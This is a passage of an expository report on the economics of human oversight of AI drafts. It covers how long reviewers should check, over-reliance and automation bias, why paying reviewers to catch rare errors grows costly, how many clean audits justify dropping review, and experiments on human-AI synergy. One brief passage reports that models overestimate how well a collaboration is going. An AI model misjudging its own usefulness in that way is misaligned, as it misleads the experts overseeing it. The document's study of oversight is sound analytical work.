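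The comparison with AI alone has also changed. Having an expert review one GPT-5.5 draft, and redo the task if the draft fails, would cost about $141 per task, nearly all of it for the expert. The draft alone might cost about a dollar. If GPT-5.5's failures were as serious as GPT-5's, about 4 drafts in 100 would be unfit for use. The employer would be paying roughly $3,200 to replace each of these, though the expert would also improve some usable but subpar drafts for that price. That could be worth paying for a hospital's care plans but far too much for a shop's weekly sales report.

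## How much checking pays

In the GDPval arithmetic, every review takes 109 minutes and catches every bad draft. Real reviewers decide how long to look, and they usually don't know whether the draft contains an error. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Lijo treats this decision as a search problem, using mathematics that US Navy researchers developed in the 1940s.

### Checking as a search

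Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors, a 10-minute check finds 86% and a 15-minute check finds 95%. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

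Repairing an error takes F minutes. An error that the reviewer misses becomes an escaped defect, meaning that it is still in the output at handover, and it costs someone K minutes later. Finding it first therefore saves K − F minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, so it saves about q(K − F)/κ minutes on average. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is above

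κ/(K − F)

If q is below this threshold, the reviewer should not check. Above it, the best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold).

If κ = 5, F = 10 and K = 600, an escaped defect takes ten hours to fix and the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. The total in the table is the expected time for checking, repairs and escaped defects.

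| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped defects | Total per draft | Total with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 22.8 min | 120 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 min | 30 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

Better drafts make this reviewer faster but not more accurate. Checking reduces the share of drafts that still contain an undiscovered error. Once that share falls to 0.85%, another minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the reviewer stops. Worse drafts take longer to reach that point, but the finished work is equally accurate. Accuracy improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer no longer checks its drafts.

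Making errors easier to find improves the finished work. If links to sources or automatic tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer of the 10% drafts would need 7.9 minutes, and escaped defects would fall to 0.42%. If the model's error rate were halved instead, the reviewer would need 8.9 minutes, and escaped defects would stay at 0.85%.

The constant 0.85% depends on the assumptions that the reviewer knows the error rate, that each draft has at most one error that matters, and that the reviewer fixes the checking time in advance. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, Lijo calculates that escaped defects are 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain an error and 0.84% when 2% do, so better drafts lead to slightly worse finished work. The rate also isn't constant with other detection curves. A safer conclusion is that sensible reviewers check good drafts less, which offsets some or all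 of the gain in accuracy.

### When a complete check is possible

Under the exponential curve, a reviewer can never be certain of having found every error. But some checks can be completed, such as comparing all nine figures in a short brief with the companies' accounts.

Suppose this full check takes 27 minutes and always finds the error, each missed error loses 600 minutes, and repairs take no time. If the only alternative is not checking, the full check saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who wants to minimize total time therefore checks every brief at an error rate of 5%, and no errors get through. If a better model lowers the rate to 4%, the reviewer stops checking and 4% of the briefs go out with an error. The finished work is then less accurate, although the average time spent on checking and errors falls from 27 minutes per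 brief to 24.

Checking what is in a draft can miss what the draft leaves out. A lawyer can look up every case that an AI-written brief cites, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the brief reveals an important case that the AI left out. The lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. If such omissions matter, a complete check could take as long as the original job, and the draft would then save no time.

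### Why over-reliance looks like a time saving

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that a person would have rejected if they had judged its reliability correctly. In Lijo's model, the reviewer over-relies on the AI by checking too little because they underestimate how often it makes errors.

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. With the other figures unchanged, the reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes. Less checking and fewer repairs save 12.3 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds 45.8 minutes per draft later. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, though a manager who times the work only until handover will see the reviewer working faster.

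If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, and still does some checking, the net loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should assume that the drafts contain more errors than they appear to.

Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it almost always made either no lookups or all nine. At 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more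 it always made all nine.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts and told it that 3% contained a wrong figure, when 30% did. The reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the drafts and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. Based on the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft by believing the false rate, but lost 135 to errors it missed. It still corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it was no worse at recognising errors. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of those briefs still contained a wrong figure.

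If the true error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been the right choice at the prices in the instructions. The experiment therefore shows how a reviewer that follows its instructions behaves when it is given a false error rate. It tested one model on one kind of brief, with errors that Lijo planted, and did not test people.

### What human reviewers miss

Experiments with people point in the same direction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but broke one of the requirements, for instance by ignoring refunds in a customer's bill. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they left the defect in place in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of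 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five cases they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

This is a problem for Lijo's detection curve, which assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. Rerunning an example that contains no refund will never reveal a mistake about refunds. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they must have spent some of that time fixing it, so the gap doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped those who missed it.

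Skill also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People also seemed more alert after a recent failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades.

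The study had no group that programmed without the agent, so it can't test for augmentation or synergy. It does allow a comparison with AI alone on these tasks, because every draft was wrong. Human review removed 39% of the errors.

Doctors did no better with written messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the doctors reviewing them caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. They found omissions about as often as factual mistakes, so omissions are not always harder to notice, at least in short texts on familiar subjects.

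The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. That fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking, but participants who thought well of AI also corrected less, which effort doesn't explain.

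Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestions, so part of each gap comes from right suggestions improving accuracy.

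Showing people the AI's answer can also undermine routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system passed to people for independent judgment because the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its wrong suggestions adopted them more than half the time.

Besides over-relying on AI advice, some people double-count evidence they share with the AI, and many doctors in the clinical datasets ignored good advice. But those doctors had diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer of a draft sees the AI's version first and may never form a separate opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. That is practical for a diagnosis, but for a long report the reviewer would have to write their own version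 first.

According to the same paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) made checking easier with an interface that showed the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Lijo's model predicts that easier checking should save time and reduce escaped defects, but in this study it only saved time.

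### Rare errors are harder to spot

Research on visual search suggests that errors are harder to find when they are rare. Lijo's model takes κ as fixed, so it assumes an error is as easy to find when 1 draft in 100 contains one as when 1 in 5 does. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

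Extra reviewers did not solve the problem. At the 10% rate, majority votes of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than individual students did, because most students leaned toward calling cells non-cancerous.

These students were labelling images, not reviewing AI drafts, so the numbers may not carry over. But if reviewers have the same tendency, that is another reason why better drafts may not produce better finished work. For example, if reviewers catch 80% of errors when 10% of drafts contain one, but only 60% when 5% do, then 2% of drafts go out with an error in both cases. Lijo's reviewer gets a similar result by deliberately checking less, whereas these reviewers could be trying as hard as ever.

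Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. For everyone, 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. The platform mixed in feedback images, for which it showed people the right answer. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these images for some people and 50% for others. With the 20% mix, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. The 50% mix reduced misses but increased false alarms. An employer could similarly give reviewers regular practice on drafts with known errors, but would have to accept that they will also query more good drafts.

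### Paying reviewers to stay attentive

So far we have assumed that reviewers weigh the cost of escaped defects as if it were their own. In practice, the employer or a customer usually bears that cost, while the reviewer does the work of checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that getting reviewers to do this work becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

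Suppose a careful check costs a worker $5 worth of effort and always finds any error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. If the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks, checking raises the worker's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks, the bonus has to be at least $500. The employer pays that $500 on almost every task, since almost every output would have been correct anyway.

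*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. A more elaborate bonus scheme may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

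The proof does not cover an employer who pays only for confirmed corrections. In the example, paying $500 per correction would cost an average of just $5 per task at a 1% error rate. But the worker would earn only about one bonus per 100 tasks, and many people would not work steadily for such an occasional reward.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the employer puts a known error in 5% of drafts and pays $100 for each one corrected, a reviewer who corrects them all earns an average of $5 per draft, no matter how rarely the AI fails. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. The employer also has to pay for preparing the planted errors and make sure that none reaches a customer. Planting errors has the further advantages of showing what share of errors reviewers catch and making errors less rare. Yin and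 colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations that assumed how workers would respond to pay, so they have not shown that real reviewers would respond this way.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three options for employers who cannot solve the problem: delay adopting better AI, use it with no human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so reviewers can concentrate on the weak ones. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues for making inspection quicker and easier, which lowers the $5 cost of effort in the example and reduces every bonus in proportion.

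### How many clean audits justify dropping review

Once a model's error rate is below the threshold, review costs more than it saves. A firm can't tell from benchmark scores whether the rate is that low, because benchmarks measure performance on other tasks. It has to audit a sample of the drafts the model produces for the firm's own work.

If the true error rate is q, the chance that k independent drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than some tolerated level, the firm needs enough clean audits that a model at that level would pass with a probability of at most 5%. The number required is about

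3 / tolerated error rate

For the 0.85% threshold, that means 352 drafts with no errors. If each audit took half an hour, the firm would spend 176 hours auditing.

A model can be good enough and still fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.5%, well below the threshold, it would have only about a 17% chance of completing 352 audits without an error. A single error would not rule the model out, but the firm would then need about 560 audits in total. The auditors also have to catch nearly every error. If they miss half, the firm needs about twice as many clean audits, so ordinary reviews that found no errors are not enough evidence.

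In one case in Lijo's experiment, review turned out to be unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are treated as independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check starts to pay. About 67 error-free audits would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 4.5%. However, the 140 briefs came from just 20 sets of company filings, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would. In a separate comparison on 20 briefs, no errors got through whether Sonnet reviewed Haiku's drafts or wrote the briefs alone, but the review arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

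The number of audits needed rises quickly with the time lost to an error. If an escaped defect meant losing 1,000 hours instead of 10, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 0.008%, and certifying it would take about 36,000 clean audits. Few firms have that many comparable drafts, and a new version of the model could make different mistakes, which would mean starting the count again.

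## Working through one task together

When a person and a model work through a task together, the person usually supplies the goal, facts the model lacks and changes of direction, while the model does much of the searching, drafting and calculation. A reviewer of AI drafts, by contrast, starts work only after the model has finished.

Suppose a baker asks a model whether to open a second shop. The model looks up rents and builds a forecast that includes the price of a new oven, and the forecast shows a loss. The baker then mentions that the old oven is idle every afternoon. The model redoes the figures with that oven supplying both shops, and the forecast now shows a profit. Neither would have found this plan alone, because the baker could not have built the forecast and the model had no information about the idle oven.

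*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 249,834 real conversations with AI and found that people mostly lead the work. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones. The study did not test whether working together produced better results than people or AI alone.

### Sharing answers and merging partial solutions

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) distinguish two ways in which a person and an AI can communicate. In additive communication, they can share only full solutions, so they solve every problem that at least one of them could solve alone. In superadditive communication, they can merge partial solutions, so they also solve some problems that neither could solve alone.

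In their model, a problem requires two kinds of knowledge. Let h be the person's knowledge, m the AI's, and F(x) the share of problems that someone with knowledge x can solve. The pair then solves

- F(h) + F(m) − F(min(h, m)) if they can share only full solutions
- F(max(h, m)) if they can merge partial ones

where min and max apply to each kind of knowledge separately. Suppose that every problem has a practical part and a technical part, and that the difficulty of one is unrelated to the difficulty of the other. The person can handle 80% of the practical parts and 40% of the technical parts. The AI can handle 50% and 90%. Alone, the person solves 80% × 40% = 32% of problems and the AI solves 45%.

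| Who can solve the problem | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Either one alone | 20% |
| Only the person | 12% |
| Only the AI | 25% |
| Neither alone, but both together | 15% |
| Nobody | 28% |

Sharing full solutions covers the first three rows, or 57%. Merging partial solutions adds the fourth, for a total of 72%. Both figures exceed the AI's 45%, so an experiment could find synergy even if the pair solved no problems that neither could solve alone. To tell the difference, researchers would need to look at problems that the person and the AI had each failed alone. Ide and Talamàs point out that existing studies of human–AI teams have not separated the gains from sharing full solutions from the gains from merging partial ones.

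The distinction affects how much a person can help as AI improves. In the example, the AI gets stuck on 55 of every 100 problems, and if the two can merge partial solutions, the person can help with 27 of those, or about half. If the AI's practical knowledge rises from 50% to 70%, it gets stuck on only 37 and the person can help with 9 of them, or about a quarter, so an hour of the person's time is worth less. If the AI instead gets better at the technical side, where it is already ahead, the person can help with a larger share of the remaining problems.

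Ide and Talamàs conclude that when the AI offers only full solutions, improving it where it is weak could raise or lower pay. The improved AI asks people fewer questions that they could have answered, but it also wastes less of their time on questions that they could not. The result for pay depends on which effect is larger.

Their model assumes that a pair solves every problem either member could solve alone, which leaves out a common way for collaboration to fail. The doctors and reviewers in earlier sections sometimes abandoned right answers or accepted wrong ones. Real pairs can therefore gain some of the fourth row and still do worse overall than the AI.

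The clearest claim of superadditive results comes from *CentaurEval* (2025), which compared people alone, AI alone and people working with coding agents on programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 0.67% in one condition and 2.89% in another, and unaided people did much worse as the problems got harder. People with agents did far better than the AI alone, and the study concludes that they solved problems neither could solve separately. Participants also reported that the decisive idea sometimes came from the AI and sometimes from the person. But an AI that fails almost every problem is an easy baseline to beat. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a current model might solve many of these problems without help.

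### An inventory experiment with all three arms

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested people, AI and the two together on the same task. Participants played a game in which they managed the stock of one product, deciding each period how much to order. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much adds storage costs.

The score is the player's profit divided by the maximum possible profit, which comes from meeting all demand with no leftover stock. If a shop could have sold 100 coats at a margin of $10 each, the maximum is $1,000. A player who sells 80 coats and pays $250 for storage makes $550 and scores 0.55. A loss scores zero.

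In a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, 69 people each played up to three games, based on real sales of a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers. They completed 187 games in total. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each person got in each game, without giving anyone the same kind twice. The AI was a language model that received a standard ordering formula's recommendation and could override it. In the main computer tests, the same set-up ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

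| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| AI that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The same AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both recommendations and the AI's reasons | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues put the better of the human and AI baselines at 0.484 when they compare the arms product by product. The value in the last row is 0.050 higher, which is the reported gain of 10.2%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), so this is good evidence of synergy in this game.

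Everyone saw the formula's recommendation, so the human baseline measures how people did with that help. That seems fair, since many firms already use such formulas and the AI had the same one. The game covered only three products, which is a more serious limit. The statistical tests show that other people would probably do well on these three, but provide little evidence about other products. Experienced buyers might also have set a higher human baseline than people in a classroom.

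People seem to have helped mainly by noticing things the AI missed. In the trousers game, a quarter of orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The AI sometimes failed to notice this and followed the formula, while people ordered more. People also ordered fewer blazers than the AI in summer and more as autumn approached.

Participants who could only guide the AI often saw the same problems. Some told it to ignore the stock supposedly in transit, or to be careful with blazers in summer. Yet guided AI did no better than the AI alone. Participants could give guidance only once every four periods, and the AI had to turn general advice into exact quantities. In this experiment, people improved on the AI's performance only when they made the final decision, though Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a better interface or a stronger model might close the gap.

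### Does anyone do better than their own best option?

An average gain can arise even if no individual pair has synergy. Suppose half of a firm's buyers score 40 alone, half score 60, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker buyers copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average with AI is 55, above the 50 that people and the AI each average alone. But each buyer has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

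Baek and colleagues therefore also compared the results with a stricter benchmark, in which each person gets the higher of their own score and the AI's. On average, people working with the AI beat this benchmark by 0.048 for swimwear and 0.022 for trousers, and fell short of it by 0.012 for blazers. Only the swimwear result was statistically significant. The mean of the three is about 0.02, so more than half of the headline gain of 0.05 may come from weak players copying the AI and strong ones ignoring it. The benchmark is probably a little too strict, though, because it includes any lucky orders people made alone.

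Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so Baek and colleagues could not observe which individuals gained. They prove a lower limit instead:

share of people who gain ≥ the largest value of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)

Here Fₐ(t) is the share of people who would score t or less under the strict benchmark, and F_b(t) is the share who score t or less when working with the AI. If 70% would score 0.5 or less under the benchmark but only 30% do so with the AI, then at least 40% of people must score higher with the AI than under the benchmark.

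The estimated limits are 60% for swimwear, 30% for blazers and 36% for trousers. With only about 20 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a limit of 10% or more, because the method picks out the largest gap between two uneven curves. The swimwear figure is strong enough to suggest that many players did better than either they or the AI would have done alone, but the other two figures are much weaker evidence of this.

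### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

The largest of these experiments took place at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which *Organization Science* published in June 2026, reports on 791 employees who spent a day in mid-2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial employee and one from research and development. Experts who did not know which group had produced a proposal rated its quality from 1 to 10.

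Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, with roughly half the labour. Adding AI to a pair made no statistically significant difference to average quality.

AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Without AI, commercial staff tended to propose commercial ideas and researchers technical ones, but this difference disappeared when they used it.

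The experiment had no AI-alone arm, so it shows augmentation but cannot test for synergy. The AI alone might have done nearly as well, since many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost word for word. But they may have shaped those sentences through their requests, and others used the AI only to discuss ideas and kept none of its text.

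Pairs without AI, however, were better at choosing which idea to develop. Everyone wrote down five ideas and then developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. But the ideas were better on average with AI, which more than made up for the worse choices. A firm might do better still if people generated ideas with AI and colleagues who had not used it chose among them, though the experiment did not test this.

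A second person may also help produce outstanding ideas. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth of all proposals about 15% of the time, compared with 5.8% for individuals without AI. Individuals with AI did only slightly better than those without it, but the difference between them and pairs with AI was of borderline significance (p = 0.06).

AI may be less useful for producing a wide range of ideas. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a Penn State experiment in which 68 pairs of people and 72 human–AI pairs brainstormed uses for everyday objects and wrote stories. The human–AI pairs listed about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10, but the human pairs' ideas differed more from one another. The AI seemed more original at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the length of its answers. Because the study compared human–AI pairs with pairs of people,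 it tests neither augmentation nor synergy.

AI help can also make people worse at a task. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with AI did better than those without it on some tasks, but gave more wrong answers on a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability. Whether AI help improves results overall therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If it raises success by 10 points on tasks that suit the model and lowers it by 20 points on those that don't, more than two thirds of the tasks must suit the model for there to be a net gain. The people doing the work often cannot tell which tasks suit the model.

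### Experts helping agents

In the newest studies, an AI agent does most of the work with help from an expert. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple, well-defined jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do on Upwork, the marketplace that employs the researchers. Experienced freelancers wrote a checklist of requirements for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement marked critical or important. When an agent failed, an expert could explain which requirements it had missed and let it try again.

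| Model | Jobs completed by AI alone | After one round of expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Expert feedback raised the completion rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from having a second attempt, since the AI working alone got only one. The experts also based their comments on the checklist used for scoring, so their help was more precise than what most clients give.

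Yi and colleagues did not score freelancers' own work in the same way, so they cannot show synergy. Freelancers had completed all of these jobs to their clients' satisfaction, and even the best hybrid failed about half of them, so people alone might well have scored higher. The choice of model mattered more than the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone completed more jobs than GPT-5 did with an expert's help.

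*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared AI alone with people who were free to use it. In October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members spent ten days on up to 17 prediction problems from industries such as insurance and healthcare. One problem was to recommend products using photographs and sales records. Luo and colleagues later ran AI agents on the same problems and calculated that the best agent would have ranked ninth.

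The study's design does not support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that collaboration outperforms either humans or AI alone. Every team could use AI, so there was no human-alone baseline. The comparison with AI alone was also uneven, because teams had ten days and the agents had ten minutes per problem, though the agents used Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the competition. The researchers had also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry.

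The ranking can also understate how well teams did, because teams scored zero on any problem they skipped, which pulled their median down. The median team scored 0.156 and the best agent 0.510, but this gap does not show that most teams would have done better to leave the work to AI. The competition does show how successful teams divided the work. People worked out why a model was failing, decided which facts about the industry mattered and chose the final approach, while AI wrote code and ran experiments. Several teams tried autonomous agents first, then switched to this arrangement.

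The way people use AI also affects their speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) studied 16 realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. AI made people 24.3% more efficient when they fitted it into their usual way of working, but slowed them by 17.7% when they used it to automate the work, mostly because they spent time checking and debugging. These figures, like those from METR's trials with software developers, compare people with and without AI and don't show how AI would perform alone.

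Agents may struggle to judge when they are being useful. *KOLAB* (2026) followed professionals working with agents on long tasks. The professionals cared more about being able to revise plans with an agent than about whether it could finish the task in one attempt. When the researchers asked leading models to predict whether an expert would adopt, change or reject an agent's contribution, the models overestimated how well the collaboration was going. An agent that makes this mistake may continue with a plan the expert has already dropped.

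Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions of data-analysis tasks and found that adding collaborators could lower performance when nobody coordinated the work. Results improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the group kept a shared record of its progress and a named member had to approve certain actions. The human members were simulated, so these results are more useful for suggesting experiments than as evidence about real teams.

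### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's model.

The proof is correct. It is written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the theorems.

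By Alpöge's account, the human contribution came mostly at the start. Alpöge had spent years learning tools the problem might need. Two quite different ideas had already been combined to give a very simple proof of a famous related result. Alpöge steered the work towards this combination, then found the right setting for trying it on the full problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead, and dozens of its steps amazed Alpöge. In one, it proposed repeating a standard construction a number of times that grows with the size of the problem, a choice Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Claude also helped write the formal proof.

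This looks like the fourth row of the earlier table, a problem that neither could solve alone. Mathematicians had tried and failed for more than 160 years, so the human-alone baseline is unusually well established, and it is reasonable to credit AI with augmentation. Nobody has reported a comparable AI-alone baseline. We can't tell from the proof whether Claude needed Alpöge's starting idea or could have found that idea, or another route, by itself with enough computing time.

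Alpöge's account of the successful conversation can show who proposed each step, but not what would have happened without a given suggestion. If Claude had not been given the idea of combining the two methods, it might have got stuck, or it might have thought of the idea a day later.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often such a pair would succeed. Even if this was their only attempt, the result is compatible with any true success rate above 5%, at 95% confidence. Other mathematicians have presumably worked with AI on famous problems and made no progress, and they are much less likely to announce it.

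To test for synergy, Anthropic could run the same version of Claude on the problem many times with the same computing budget. Some runs would get only the problem statement, some would also get Alpöge's starting idea, and some would have a mathematician guiding the work throughout. If the first group never succeeded and the second often did, the idea was the crucial human contribution. If only the third group succeeded, the continuing guidance mattered too. The version used would have to be trained before the announcement, because later ones may have learned the published proof.

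## Measuring the joint success rate

A firm may know that a model gets 60% of its tasks right and that its staff get 80% right. Those two figures do not tell it how often the two will succeed together. If a person reviews AI drafts and redoes the ones they reject, the joint success rate is

a(1 − f) + (1 − w)h_r

Here a is the share of drafts that are correct, and f is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The first term therefore counts the good drafts that get through. The second counts the rejected tasks that the person then does correctly, where w is the acceptance rate and h_r is the person's success rate on those tasks. If the reviewer catches a share s of the wrong drafts, the acceptance rate is

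w = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Suppose the reviewer rejects 5% of correct drafts and 70% of wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is 69%. The table shows the outcomes for 100 tasks.

| What happens to the draft | Tasks | Right in the end if h_r is 80% | Right in the end if h_r is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected and redone | 31 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
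| Total | 100 | 81.8 | 77.2 |

If the person does as well on the rejected tasks as on tasks in general, the hybrid reaches 82%, slightly better than either alone. But tasks that a model fails are often hard for people too. If the person gets only 65% of the rejected tasks right, the hybrid reaches 77%, which is worse than having the person do everything, though it may be cheaper. For the hybrid to match the human-alone baseline, the person has to get about 74% of the rejected tasks right. The GDPval and cost-of-pass calculations avoid this problem by assuming that the expert always succeeds.

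Even with perfect reviewing, the two standalone scores are consistent with any joint success rate from 80% to 100%. The person fails on 20 of the 100 tasks and the model on 40. If all 20 of the person's failures are among the model's 40, the person can fix only 20 of the model's failures, and 80 tasks succeed. If none of them are, the person can fix all 40, and all 100 tasks succeed.

The draft can also change how well the person does. A failed draft may contain a useful outline, or it may lead the person into the same error. So h_r has to be measured on tasks that people redo after rejecting a draft, and their success rate on fresh tasks is only a rough guide to it.

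A firm's ordinary records show the acceptance rate and little else. To find the other quantities, an auditor has to check samples of both accepted and rejected drafts. In the example, the auditor would find that 17% of accepted drafts were wrong and 10% of rejected ones were right. The auditor could then work out a, f and s from those two figures and the 69% acceptance rate.

### What a fair test needs

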